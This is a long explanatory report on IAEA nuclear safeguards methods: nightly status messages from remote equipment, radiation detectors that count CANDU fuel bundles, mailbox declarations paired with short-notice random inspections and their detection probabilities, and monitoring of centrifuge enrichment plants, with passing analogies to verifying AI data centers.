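State-of-health data are messages in which equipment reports its own power, memory, faults and signs of tampering. By 2011 the IAEA was collecting them from its remote systems every night and displaying them on large screens in Vienna, where technicians could look up a fault and what colleagues had already done about it. They could often fix a problem without traveling to the plant.

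These messages are valuable because they alert the IAEA soon after a camera stops recording. Inspectors can still use pictures that arrive late, but they can't recover pictures that were never taken. Suppose inspectors visit a store once a year and the camera breaks at a random time between visits. On average, the IAEA will discover the fault six months later, leaving a six-month gap in its record, and it may have to measure everything in the store again. With nightly status messages, it learns of the fault within about a day. If a technician then needs two weeks to get there, the gap is about 15 days.

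For a store that inspectors check once a year, it may therefore be enough to transmit only the status messages and collect the pictures at the next visit. This would not work for separated plutonium, because its detection goal is one month.

Status messages also miss some problems. A camera can have full power and free memory while a stack of crates blocks its view. If pictures reach Vienna, software there can detect a black scene or an inspector can notice the crates. If only status messages leave the plant, the equipment on site must detect the problem. The IAEA's 2026 priorities include faster detection of breaches in unattended systems, including damage to the conduits that protect their cables.

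### Full transmission, status only, or local storage

States differ in what data they allow to leave their plants, even though the additional protocol obliges those that have accepted it to permit transmission. A state can also allow different data to leave different plants. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* (2022) lists states' hesitancy, data security, and unreliable power and communications among the obstacles to wider use of remote monitoring.

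With full transmission, pictures and measurements leave the plant along with the status messages. The IAEA recently approved routine remote transmission of this kind for the power reactors of the United Arab Emirates. The host gets fewer and shorter inspections, and its operator has to provide less support for them. Plant staff also receive less radiation because they spend less time helping inspectors service equipment.

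A plant with more to hide from competitors or potential bomb makers may prefer to send out as little data as possible. An early IAEA enrichment monitor was designed only to detect whether a plant was producing highly enriched uranium. Twice a day it transmitted state-of-health data, and an alarm if it could not confirm that the uranium was low-enriched. This arrangement gives early warning of faults and of the most important violation at such a plant, without sending out a stream of detailed measurements.

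Local storage keeps all data at the plant until the IAEA collects it. In December 2021, Iran insisted on an especially strict version of this for cameras at a centrifuge workshop near Karaj. According to The Hindu's *Iran*, an Iranian official said that Iran and the IAEA would jointly control full memory cards, and that the agency would not see the pictures until sanctions ended. Iran was using the recordings as leverage to get sanctions lifted, which technical safeguards for confidentiality cannot prevent.

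Iran also claimed that outsiders could hack the cameras and use them for spying. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2021 that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, responded by showing journalists a sample camera with its storage and batteries inside. He said a cyberattack was impossible because the camera was not connected to a general network, and that physical tampering would leave a trace. The IAEA agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera with its inspectors present.

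Disconnecting the camera largely removes the risk of a remote attack, which matters to a host state that fears espionage, but it also stops the nightly status message, which matters to an inspectorate that fears undetected faults. A one-way link that carries only a short, fixed status message might satisfy both, if the host can check that nothing else passes through it. Owners of AI data centers have valuable software and customers' data to protect, so they would probably raise the same objection to connected cameras as Iran did.

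### What remote data preserved in the pandemic and in Ukraine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, travel restrictions meant that remote sensor networks at US national laboratories had to run unattended for longer than anyone had previously tested (Pawley, Legett and colleagues, 2023). The laboratories use their own facilities to develop methods for monitoring the production of nuclear material. The networks did not belong to the IAEA, and nobody at these friendly sites had a reason to interfere with them, so the experience provides better evidence about how long such equipment can run unattended than about how well it resists tampering.

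If an inspection visit is canceled, a remotely connected camera can keep sending pictures to the IAEA. A camera with only local storage can keep recording, and a card that holds 150,000 pictures would last almost three years at one picture every ten minutes. If inspectors came six months late, the IAEA would lose no pictures, but it would learn nothing from them until then. A metal cup seal can't be checked until an inspector arrives.

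The war in Ukraine has been a harder test of remote monitoring, because it endangers the equipment and its connections as well as the inspectors. The IAEA has said that remote data were vital to continuity of knowledge there, but it was assessing its own systems, and inspectors still could not verify some of the country's nuclear material in 2025.

The IAEA nevertheless plans to rely on remote data for more of Ukraine's nuclear material. It is preparing unattended monitoring with remote transmission for the structure that encloses the reactor destroyed in 1986, in addition to the central spent fuel store at Chornobyl. It expects installation of the supporting infrastructure to finish in 2026, before work starts on stabilizing or dismantling the old shelter around the reactor.

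## Counting nuclear fuel with unattended radiation detectors

Radiation detectors can show whether a moving cask holds fuel, which cameras cannot. Fuel that has been in a reactor gives off enough radiation to register on a detector several meters away, even through steel. A detector on the route out of the reactor can therefore count spent fuel as it passes, with no inspector present.

### What the detectors register

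When uranium atoms split in a reactor, they leave unstable fragments that give off gamma rays, a penetrating radiation similar to X-rays. Spent fuel also emits neutrons, mostly from the plutonium and curium that build up in it. The gamma rays alone are enough to show that spent fuel is passing. At reactors that run on plutonium fuel, the IAEA places several detectors along the fuel's route and uses the mix of neutrons and gamma rays to tell whether fresh fuel, spent fuel or some other irradiated material is going by.

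To sneak spent fuel past a detector, someone would have to surround it with heavy shielding. For a test at a Canadian reactor, described in *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor*, Halbig and Monticone (1990) built a 1,365 kg lead shield just to protect their electronics. A shield around the fuel would have to travel through automated machinery that has no place for it. The operator also can't switch off the radiation, which fades at a rate that nothing in the plant can change, whereas computation has no equivalent emission.

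A detector covers only its own route, so the IAEA also installs "yes/no" monitors at openings through which fuel should never pass. These monitors show whether any irradiated fuel has come out, but they do not count it.

### Why CANDU reactors need constant counting

CANDU reactors refuel while running. Most other power reactors have to shut down to refuel, which outside observers would notice. In a CANDU reactor, a machine at one end pushes fresh fuel into a horizontal channel, and a machine at the other end catches the spent fuel. The fuel comes in bundles of metal tubes about half a meter long, and the machines often move two bundles at a time.

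Halbig and Monticone put the output of one reactor at 55 to 65 bundles a week, or roughly 3,000 a year. *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada* (Gao and Desta, 2016) gives a higher figure of about 5,000 a year for each Canadian power reactor.

One missing bundle is far from enough for a bomb. A spent bundle holds only about 70 grams of plutonium, so it would take roughly 110 of them to make up the significant quantity of 8 kg. But small errors can add up if they always go in the same direction. If a reactor discharged 5,000 bundles a year and a counter regularly missed 2% of them, it would miss 100 bundles a year, close to a significant quantity.

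*An Irradiated Fuel Bundle Counter* (Campbell and Todd, 1975) described a prototype counter from Sandia Laboratories. By 1987, most CANDU reactors had a counter at each port through which spent fuel leaves for the storage pond, according to *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer*. These counters detect fuel only when it arrives at the port, so the IAEA also wanted to detect it as it left the reactor core.

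### The core discharge monitor

A core discharge monitor has to work inside the reactor vault, where background radiation is intense and nobody can enter while the reactor is running. Its main detectors filter out the weaker gamma rays in this background. Each one is a neutron counter surrounded by heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen. Only a gamma ray with an energy above 2.2 million electronvolts can knock a neutron out of this hydrogen for the counter to register.

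Halbig and Monticone tested the idea in 1987 at the Bruce A power station in Ontario. They put their detectors, including one that used beryllium instead of heavy water, on the trolley that carries the fueling machine. The equipment took a reading about every ten seconds and ran unattended for five weeks.

In one recording, the signal starts at a steady background of about 1,300 counts a second. It jumps when the machine pushes two bundles out of the core, and again nine minutes later when the next pair comes out. The second peak is higher because those bundles had been closer to the middle of the reactor and had absorbed more neutrons. Between pushes, the signal falls slowly as the fuel sits in the machine.

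Other features of the data could cause a simple program to miscount. Some peaks have a small bump on their leading edge because the machine pulls the bundles back slightly and pushes them again to check that they are secure. A program that counted every rise would record an extra push. Later in the recording, the signal rose to a high plateau that the researchers couldn't explain until they asked the plant's fuel handlers. The fueling machine, full of spent fuel, had come down onto the trolley, only one to three meters from the detectors.

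The researchers also checked that the signal came from freshly discharged fuel. While the fuel was stationary, they could separate its radiation into three components, with half-lives of 52 seconds, 16 minutes and 75 minutes. Cobalt and cesium, the most likely other sources, have half-lives of years. The short half-lives would also make a discharge hard to fake with an ordinary industrial radiation source.

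The detectors registered many, but not all, of the pushes at the opposite end of the reactor, and those signals were barely above the background. A permanent system therefore needs detectors at both ends. Larson, Halbig and colleagues describe one in *Automated Software Analysis of Nuclear Core Discharge Data*, with two measuring stations at each end. Each station has two neutron detectors and two gamma detectors. One of the neutron detectors is wired to the neighboring station's electronics, so a single electronics failure does not leave that part of the reactor unmonitored.

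Such a system produces about 157,000 readings a day, too many for an inspector to review by eye. Larson and colleagues wrote software that flags readings that differ from the recent average by more than 10%, then groups flags that are close together. With a higher threshold, it picks out only the large peaks, each representing a pair of bundles. The software also estimates the reactor's power from the background radiation, to within about 5%.

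They judged that the software performed very well, but they had only 30 days of data, with about 170 discharges. All of the discharges happened during the reactor's start-up, when the operator was rearranging fuel, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would perform over years of normal refueling.

The first large installation had 64 detectors spread over a kilometer at a power station with several reactors. *Performance Results from the First Integrated NDA VXI Safeguards System* (Bot and Messner, 1997) describes it as quite successful but very complex. It needed three main computers, 17 other pieces of computerized equipment, and expensive software that the IAEA could not easily adapt for other plants. From early 1997, the IAEA installed a modular replacement at several plants around the world. This system can handle from one to 96 detectors without a redesign and runs the core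 discharge monitor and the bundle counter together.

Reliability matters more here than in most places because repairs in the vault are so difficult. Halbig and Monticone expected their type of detector to need very little maintenance and no adjustment for 20 years. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, the agency ran every new unattended system on simulated signals in Vienna for at least 90 days before installing it, to catch early failures while technicians could still reach the parts.

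### Direction and number at the bundle counter

The bundle counter sits on the route from the fueling machine to the storage pond. Its detectors have narrow openings in their shielding, so each one responds only to fuel directly in front of it. With two or more detectors in a row, the counter can determine how many bundles passed and in which direction.

Suppose detector A is near the reactor, detector B is two meters closer to the pond, and a fuel bundle half a meter long moves past them at ten centimeters a second. These figures are illustrative. Time starts when the fuel reaches the first detector on its path.

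| Transfer | Signal at A | Signal at B |
|---|---|---|
| One bundle to the pond | 0–5 s | 20–25 s |
| Two bundles to the pond, end to end | 0–10 s | 20–30 s |
| One bundle back to the reactor | 20–25 s | 0–5 s |
| One bundle to the pond, stopping for a minute in front of A | 0–65 s | 80–85 s |
| One bundle that turns back halfway to B | 0–5 s and 15–20 s | None |

The order of the signals shows which way the fuel is moving. In the first case, the fuel takes 20 seconds to cover the two meters between the detectors, so its speed is 0.1 meters a second. It spends five seconds in front of A, so it must be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 meters long, which is one bundle. In the second case, the signal lasts ten seconds, so the fuel is one meter long, or two bundles. The height of the signal is a less reliable guide to the number of bundles, as the unequal peaks at Bruce A showed.

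When a bundle stops in front of A, the signal there is much longer than the one at B, and software can recognize the mismatch. If the bundle stops between the detectors, both signals last the normal five seconds but the delay between them grows. With a one-minute stop, the same calculation would give a bundle length of only 12.5 centimeters. No such bundle exists, so the software should flag the event instead of counting it.

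The last case in the table, two signals at A and none at B, is harder to interpret. One bundle may have gone out and come back. Alternatively, two bundles may have passed A and left the route before reaching B, or gone to the pond as usual while B was broken. To tell which happened, an inspector would need a third detector, a camera, or a status message showing whether B was working.

Real counters have used more than two detectors from early on. Allen and Stirling (1979), in *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter*, tested a design with four Geiger counters on a machine that simulated fuel transfers. A microprocessor interpreted the signals and printed a log of the bundles' movements. According to the IAEA's handbook, a counter with well-placed detectors and the right software for the plant can also handle two bundles moving together, as they normally do.

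The readings have to be frequent enough, though. At the 1987 test's rate of one reading every ten seconds, the counter in the example could not reliably tell a five-second signal from a ten-second one, so it could mistake two bundles for one.

Operators sometimes return bundles from the pond to the reactor, so fuel moving in that direction is not necessarily suspicious. The counter still has to record these movements. If it counted a bundle on both trips to the pond but missed the trip back, the IAEA's records would show two bundles in the pond instead of one.

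*Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program* (Stirling, Allen and Shorey) found that the design of a plant's fuel-handling equipment strongly influences the cost and effectiveness of safeguards. The IAEA can add a counter later, even at a station designed without provision for one. *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B* (Ironside and Gordon, 1985) describes such a case, but the installers had to fit their work around the start-up of a large power station.

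### Comparing the count with the declaration

Inspectors compare the operator's own record of every fuel movement with the data from both monitors. If the operator declares that 60 bundles left the core in pairs over a week and that all of them reached the pond, the core discharge monitor should show 30 large peaks and the bundle counter 60 bundles going toward the pond.

If the core monitor shows 31 peaks, equivalent to 62 bundles, but the bundle counter shows only 60, two bundles may have left the core without reaching the pond. They could still be in the fueling machine, where fuel in the Bruce A test spent about five hours. Or the extra peak may not have been a push. If inspectors can rule out both explanations, they have to look for another route out of the vault. If both monitors indicate 62 bundles, the operator's declaration is probably wrong.

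The IAEA's review software now combines the results from both monitors, but this did not work well everywhere. In *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (2021), Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl report that some CANDU reactors discharge fuel by a method that makes the core signal hard to break down into individual bundles. They tried several kinds of machine learning on this signal. Neural networks gave good results but needed a lot of computing power. A decision tree, which classifies a signal through a series of simple tests, did at least as well, and people can follow how it reaches its answer. The IAEA chose the decision tree for these reactors.

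Alessandrello and colleagues report that counting efficiency improved by more than 20% over the traditional methods. A gain that large suggests that the older software had real trouble at these plants. The figure doesn't measure how many bundles either method misses, because it is not an error rate.

Whitlock and Trask (2011), in *Operational Transparency*, propose comparing the monitors' readings with those from the operator's own instruments as well. A CANDU control system already records the position of the fueling machine and conditions throughout the core. The IAEA had access to such data but used them only to investigate anomalies. Whitlock and Trask argue that an operator would struggle to fake hundreds of related measurements consistently. They acknowledge that because the data come from the operator's equipment, the IAEA would need a way to authenticate them at the source.

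### Counting items and measuring material

A bundle counter would give the same result whether a bundle held a lot of plutonium or very little. The IAEA distinguishes three kinds of loss, each of which requires a more precise method than the one before:

- **A whole item is missing.** Inspectors can find this by counting.
- **Part of an item's contents is missing.** Inspectors weigh the item or measure its radiation, which can determine the amount of material to within a few percent.
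- **Someone has removed small amounts over a long time.** The IAEA takes samples for laboratory analysis, typically accurate to better than 1%.

Counting works well for CANDU fuel because the plutonium is sealed inside metal tubes, so anyone trying to get it has to take the whole bundle or cut it open behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing and enrichment plants handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas rather than in countable units, so the IAEA has to measure the material itself.

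Someone still has to confirm that the bundles are what they seem. *Verification of CANDU-Type Spent Fuel Bundles Without Fuel Movement* describes tests in a storage pond that combined an optical device for counting the bundles with a radiation measurement. The radiation measurement was qualitative, so it could confirm that a bundle had the characteristics of spent fuel but could not determine how much plutonium was inside.

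Larson and colleagues tried to use the core discharge monitor to estimate burnup as well as count discharges. Burnup measures how much energy the fuel has produced, and it matters because fuel that leaves a reactor early contains plutonium better suited to weapons. They trained a neural network to sort discharges into four classes of burnup, and it correctly classified 33 of 40 discharges that were not in its training data. The start-up data covered only a few of the positions in a channel. Classification would be harder in normal operation, when fuel would pass through all of them.

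### Detectors that trigger cameras

At plants that make plutonium fuel, the IAEA pairs radiation detectors with neutron-triggered cameras because the detectors measure plutonium canisters without identifying them. The camera photographs the canister's identification number, and the time of the photo links that number to the measurement.

Unattended detectors allow the IAEA to check a plant's stock without watching every step. An inspector gives the operator an electronic list of canisters. Plant staff bring them to the detector during a normal shift, with no inspector present, and the inspector collects the results at the end. The operator doesn't choose which canisters to present, and photographs show whether it brought the right ones.

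The trigger level has to suit the site. If it is too low, background radiation keeps setting off the camera, and if it is too high, a small or partly shielded item may pass without a picture. If the detector records continuously, inspectors can tell from a peak without a picture that the trigger or the camera failed. The camera should also take pictures at fixed intervals in case the detector fails.

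### Following fuel into dry storage

Gao and Desta report that spent CANDU fuel stays in the pond for seven to ten years before the operator moves it into dry storage. This transfer breaks the chain of evidence from the bundle counter and the pond cameras, so the IAEA has to make sure that the fuel leaving the pond is the fuel that arrives in dry storage.

For casks that travel to concrete silos, the IAEA described this sequence in 2016:

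1. At the pond, the operator loads the fuel into a transport cask. A battery-powered neutron detector on the cask records the radiation level throughout the journey, so a change could reveal that someone had removed fuel. It can run for about eight weeks without service.
2. Before the transfer, the IAEA installs two gamma detectors at different heights in tubes at the silo. As the fuel goes down, it passes the upper detector first. If someone pulled it back out, the order would be reversed, as with the bundle counter.
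3. Cameras record the transfer, and a cabinet stores the detectors' data. One cabinet can serve up to eight silos.
4. When the silo is full, inspectors take out the detectors and put seals in their place, and the operator welds the cover shut.

The detectors are needed only while fuel is moving, so the IAEA can reuse them at the next silo. Once the fuel is in place, the seals and the weld keep the detectors' count valid.

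Dry storage still takes up a lot of the IAEA's time. By 2016, Canada had more than 2,000 storage containers of one type alone, and its operators were adding more every week. Among other measures, the IAEA records a radiation profile of each of these containers. Gao and Desta describe safeguarding Canada's spent fuel as a resource challenge.

Whitlock and Trask likewise note that CANDU reactors cost the IAEA more to safeguard than other designs, because inspectors must verify daily fuel movements and frequent transfers to dry storage. They credit remote monitoring and less frequent inspections with significant savings in both areas, but do not say how many inspection days either measure saved at any station. The detectors account for only part of the savings, because the IAEA's greater confidence in Canada as a whole also allowed it to inspect less often and at random.

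Canada received the third most inspection effort of any state in 2024, even after large reductions, according to *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (2024). The IAEA was then developing an approach that would use more equipment to verify the loading and transfer of spent fuel at CANDU stations.

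## Combining advance declarations with random inspections

Fresh uranium fuel is much harder to count from a distance than spent fuel because it gives off far less radiation. The factories that make it take in cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and ship finished fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. Material arrives and leaves all year, so an inspector who visits on a fixed date sees only what is there at the time. The US Pacific Northwest Laboratory concluded in a study for the IAEA that checking everything that passes through would take a lot of inspectors.

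The IAEA combines two measures at these plants. In a mailbox declaration, the operator records what it has before it knows whether inspectors will come, and cannot change the record afterwards. In a short-notice random inspection, inspectors arrive on a randomly chosen date, with a few hours' warning, and compare the record with what they find.

### The mailbox procedure

1. The operator enters what it has received, produced and shipped, normally every day. Each entry gives the item's identity and uranium content.
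2. The operator keeps each item on site for an agreed time after declaring it. A guide by the IAEA (2014) puts the normal hold at one to three working days.
3. The IAEA draws the inspection dates at random. It typically gives less than 48 or 24 hours' notice, and in South Korea two hours.
4. On arrival, the inspectors read the mailbox, work out which items should still be on site, and pick some of them at random.
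5. They put temporary seals on the chosen items, then measure them.

Suppose the operator has taken the uranium out of four fuel assemblies and put something worthless in its place. If it could write its inventory after the inspectors arrived, it could leave out the four dummies or claim to have shipped them the day before. With a mailbox, it has to declare its inventory before they arrive. If it declares the dummies as real, the inspectors may pick one and measure it. If it leaves them out, its books still show that uranium somewhere in the plant, and the yearly stocktaking will reveal a gap, which the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for".

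The mailbox only prevents the operator from changing its declarations after submitting them. With enough warning, an operator could still replace a dummy with a real assembly before the inspectors arrive, so the notice must be shorter than the time a swap would take.

In *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994) give three conditions for drawing conclusions about a whole year's production from a sample. Every item must be available for checking at some point, which is the purpose of the hold. The operator must declare each item's contents before it knows which items the inspectors will check. Nobody may alter an item between selection and measurement, which is why temporary seals are used. These conditions don't depend on any property of uranium, so a similar record could cover chip inventories or computing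 jobs.

### The chance of catching a false entry

Say the operator makes false entries on F of the plant's D operating days, and an inspection on any of those days would expose them. One random inspection misses them with probability 1 − F/D. With r inspections, the chance that at least one falls on a day with a false entry is:

P = 1 − (1 − F/D)^r

Take six inspections a year and 250 operating days. If the operator cheats on one day, the chance is 1 − (249/250)^6, or 2.4%. If it cheats on 50 days, the chance is 1 − (200/250)^6, or about 74%. Someone who needs to cheat only once will probably get away with it, but someone who has to keep cheating probably won't. (The formula allows the same date to come up twice. Ruling that out changes the second result only from 73.8% to 74.2%.)

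Requiring the operator to hold items on site improves these odds. Without a hold, an item could arrive and leave on the same day, so inspectors would have only that day to catch it. With a ten-day hold, six inspections can cover up to 60 of the 250 days, so up to 24% of the items will be on site during an inspection. The expected share is closer to 22%, because some randomly timed inspections will fall within ten days of each other and catch the same items twice.

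Five false items whose ten-day holds don't overlap would expose the operator for 50 days, so the chance that an inspection finds at least one of them on site is again about 74%.

Many items stay longer than the agreed hold, but the IAEA can't rely on that, because a cheating operator would ship falsely declared items as soon as the hold ended and keep the others longer.

Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated how hold times trade off against inspections for cylinders at an enrichment plant. The IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium is a 50% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, in this case 75 kg of uranium-235, within a year. These four combinations would meet it:

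| Random inspections a year | Hold for each cylinder | Assumed length of an inspection | Days on site a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 30 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 30 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 42 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 36 |

In every row, the number of inspections multiplied by the hold is 200 days or just under, so halving the inspections means roughly doubling the hold. Boyer and colleagues favored 10 to 14 inspections because they expected operators to reject holds of a month and the IAEA to object to 18 inspections. The plants they considered already had 12 scheduled inspections a year and a nominal hold of 30 days.

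### How many items to measure

Inspectors who arrive while a false item is on site still have to pick it. Suppose N items are present, m of them are false, and the inspectors measure n. Any one false item escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^m. If the IAEA is willing to accept a probability β of missing them all, it can solve for n:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/m))

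To find m, the IAEA divides the significant quantity by the amount of material in one item. If each assembly contains about 19 kg of uranium-235 (an illustrative figure), the operator would have to falsify four assemblies to get the significant quantity of 75 kg. With 40 assemblies on site, a 50% chance of finding at least one of the four requires 40 × (1 − 0.5^(1/4)) = 6.4 measurements, which rounds up to seven. A 95% chance requires 22.

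This assumes that all four false assemblies are on site at the same time. A careful operator would spread them over the year so that inspectors never met more than one at a time. Measuring seven assemblies out of 40 finds a single false one only 17.5% of the time. With six inspections a year and a ten-day hold, the chance of catching at least one of the four drops to about 16%. Even measuring every assembly on site at each visit would raise it only to about 65%.

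Boyer and colleagues ran into the same problem. In most of their calculations, to reach a 50% chance overall, inspectors needed a 60–80% chance of selecting a falsified cylinder that was on site.

A declared assembly that doesn't exist is much easier to detect than a dummy, because inspectors can check the tags on all 40 assemblies without measuring any of them.

### The 1993 trial in South Carolina

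The idea dates from 1983, when L. M. Brenner suggested it in a private communication. Gordon and Sanborn developed it the next year for a US centrifuge plant, in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection* (1984). The plant was going to ship everything it produced to sites outside IAEA safeguards, so inspectors would have had no later chance to check the product.

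Fishbone and colleagues tested the procedure for six months in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. Their mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer sealed in an aluminum box with its keyboard inside, so plant staff could reach only a floppy disk drive. Every working day, staff switched the computer on and inserted a disk with the latest entries, and the computer added its own date to them. They also faxed the data to Vienna, so the IAEA had a second copy.

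The system recorded four kinds of event, which the team called births (when an assembly was produced), changes, deaths (when it was packed for transport) and shipments. The mailbox received about 2,700 entries covering about 1,000 assemblies.

Inspectors made eight unannounced visits between March and August, each lasting two or three days. Software on a portable computer combined the new entries with the inventory from the previous visit to list what should be in the plant. The plant took about 75 minutes to produce its own list for comparison. Inspectors identified the assemblies they would verify about three hours after arriving, except on visits when they put this off until the second day.

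On average, about 160 assemblies were on site, and about 24 of them were still within the planned hold. The inspectors checked the tags of those 24, gave about three a quick gamma-ray check, and measured about two others more precisely with a neutron detector. At that rate, a single dummy among the 24 would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of not being measured.

The trial tested whether the procedures were workable, and Fishbone and colleagues concluded that they were. The trial couldn't show how well the procedures would work against a cheat, because Westinghouse was cooperating. But Fishbone and colleagues argue, on theoretical grounds, for random visits even when the chance of detection is small, because the same number of scheduled visits would leave part of the plant's flow completely unchecked.

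### Routine use in Japan and South Korea

In early 1996, the IAEA began introducing unannounced inspections as part of a wider reform. Osabe and Okamura, in *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, trace the reform to the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea. The Japanese government and the fuel manufacturer Japan Nuclear Fuel worked with the IAEA to introduce random inspections, and the first took place at the company's plant in January 1998. The IAEA planned to extend the scheme to Japan's other fuel fabrication plants in 1999, after rehearsals. Osabe and Okamura expected that, under ideal conditions, the scheme would make interim inspections fewer and more effective.

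*Development of Automatic Quality Check Software in Mailbox Declaration*, by Kim, Shim and colleagues, reports that South Korea's fuel plant has had random inspections since 2007. The operator now sends its declaration by encrypted email, from one computer that the IAEA has equipped with a security token. The operator can't take the message back once it has arrived, so the plant doesn't need a sealed box. Four or five inspectors come for two days, three or four times a year. That adds up to about 30 person-days (a person-day is one inspector on site for one day), about the same as the yearly inventory check.

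Kim and colleagues describe the main aim as verifying 100% of the material flowing in and out, which can only mean that every item is open to selection. With a three-day hold, the longest the IAEA normally uses, four inspections a year would cover about 12 of 250 operating days. Only about 5% of the year's items would be certain to still be on site when inspectors arrived. As the sampling example shows, inspectors would have a small chance of catching a few false entries spread across the year, but an operator that falsified its entries every day would likely be caught at the first inspection.

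### Leaked dates, delays and missed holds

Applying for a visa before each visit warns the host state well in advance, whatever the official notice period. The additional protocol therefore requires states to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Travel can still reveal the date of an inspection. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995), a later paper on the South Carolina trial, reports that most inspectors came directly from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office.

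A short flight leaves less time for news of an inspection to spread, but border officials still see the inspectors arrive. This matters little if the suspected cheat is a private company with no access to border records. If the suspect is the state itself, it has notice from the time the inspectors reach the airport, or earlier. An inspectorate could make arrivals less useful as a warning by basing inspectors in the country permanently, or by also sending them when no inspection is planned.

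Inspectors can also be delayed at the gate, because some states' laws require an official to be present at every inspection, and that official may live hours from the plant. The IAEA's guide describes an arrangement in which a plant employee stands in until the official arrives, and notes that several states have changed their laws to make unannounced inspections easier. Plants also need entry procedures that work without an appointment. In rehearsals at South Korean reactors, inspectors reached the places they needed within two hours, once the plants had arranged radiation checks, work permits and crane operators.

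Late entries weaken the scheme because an item might leave before the operator has declared it. At Westinghouse, about 80% of the entries for assemblies came one day after the event, and another 15% came three days after, mostly because nobody made entries at weekends. The plant declared every assembly before packing it, but for about ten (1%), the mailbox received both entries on the same day, so inspectors had practically no chance to check those assemblies.

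The holds caused more trouble because the plant often packed assemblies early to keep production moving. The planned hold was seven days until June and four days after that, but about 20% of the packed assemblies had stayed four days or fewer, and about 40% seven days or fewer. Inspectors can see from the mailbox which items left early, but by then it is too late to measure them. If an inspectorate tolerates early departures, a cheating operator can make sure its false items leave early.

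Honest mistakes also look like false entries at first. The inspectors in South Carolina found discrepancies between the mailbox, the plant's own list and the assemblies in storage. Some arose because the plant kept working while the inspectors compared the lists. Others came from data errors, inaccessible items and limits of the software. The inspectors had to check source documents and question staff to resolve them. Kim and colleagues developed software that automatically checks the quality of mailbox entries, which should catch some errors before an inspector has to investigate them.

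The scheme requires the operator to complete daily paperwork, have staff available at short notice to escort inspectors, and store finished assemblies that it could otherwise ship. Westinghouse produced about 1,000 assemblies in six months, so each extra day of holding them would add five or six to storage.

Operators can also save time, as in the IAEA guide's example of reactor sites moving spent fuel into dry storage. Inspectors used to be present throughout these transfers. If a machine broke down, they either went back to the office or waited, sometimes for weeks, and the operator could not resume without them. The IAEA replaced this with cameras, remote monitoring, unannounced inspections and a mailbox in which the operator reported schedule changes almost immediately. The operator no longer had to wait for inspectors, and the staff who had escorted them could do other work.

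## Monitoring an enrichment plant without exposing its centrifuges

At an enrichment plant, the IAEA has to check what comes out of machines that its inspectors are not allowed to examine closely. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate fissile uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Manufacturers keep centrifuge designs secret from competitors, and governments also protect the designs because they would help another state build a secret plant. But the same centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make bomb material if the operator reconnects the pipes between them.

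The operator feeds uranium hexafluoride gas from cylinders into cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges. The cascades produce two streams. The product contains more uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails contain less. Each stream flows through a collecting pipe, called a header, to a station where it fills another cylinder.

Boyer and colleagues list three kinds of misuse that the IAEA wants to detect:

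- The operator makes highly enriched uranium.
- The operator diverts some of its declared low-enriched uranium.
- The operator enriches uranium that it never declared. Neither the extra feed nor the extra product appears in the plant's accounts, so the accounts still balance.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

States and inspectorates argued for more than a decade about how much of a centrifuge plant inspectors could see, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history based on released government papers. The six countries that had the technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) negotiated a common approach with the IAEA and Euratom from November 1980 to March 1983.

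Although Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment business jointly through the company URENCO, they could not agree on a shared position for much of the first year. Walker writes that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectorates for the plant at Almelo.

The compromise was to do most of the measuring outside the cascade halls. Inspectors would visit these areas 12 to 15 times a year to check records, weigh cylinders and take samples. They would also enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year under an arrangement called limited-frequency unannounced access. The operator would have to let them in within two hours of a request, whether they made it during a scheduled inspection or on a day when they weren't expected. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* presents this as the best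 way to reconcile credible safeguards with secrecy and a tolerable burden on the operator.

Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment. It is probably too short to undo the pipework for making highly enriched uranium, though this depends on the plant.

The negotiators wanted a simple pass-or-fail measurement inside the halls to show whether the product gas was below 20% uranium-235, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards* adds that the approach was meant to apply equally to all technology holders. Equal treatment matters commercially because no company wants to reveal more than its competitors do.

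Inspectors also look for undeclared feed or withdrawal points, undocumented pipes leaving the hall, and changes to the piping. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) recommends fixed inspection routes that let inspectors see the necessary pipes but not the proprietary technology. Operators may curtain off or cover equipment only if restricting access to the area would not protect it well enough. Sensitive design documents can stay at the plant, in storage sealed by both the IAEA and the state.

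The compromise did not cover undeclared feed. Boyer and colleagues report that the IAEA did not address this problem in earnest until April 2005, and that in 2006 it had no means of detecting undeclared feed, though it visited centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year. In their example, the operator of a medium-sized plant has a fifth more capacity than it admits, and could use the hidden capacity to make a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium in 19 days. The IAEA would need 13 random inspections a year to have a 50% chance of arriving on one of those days.

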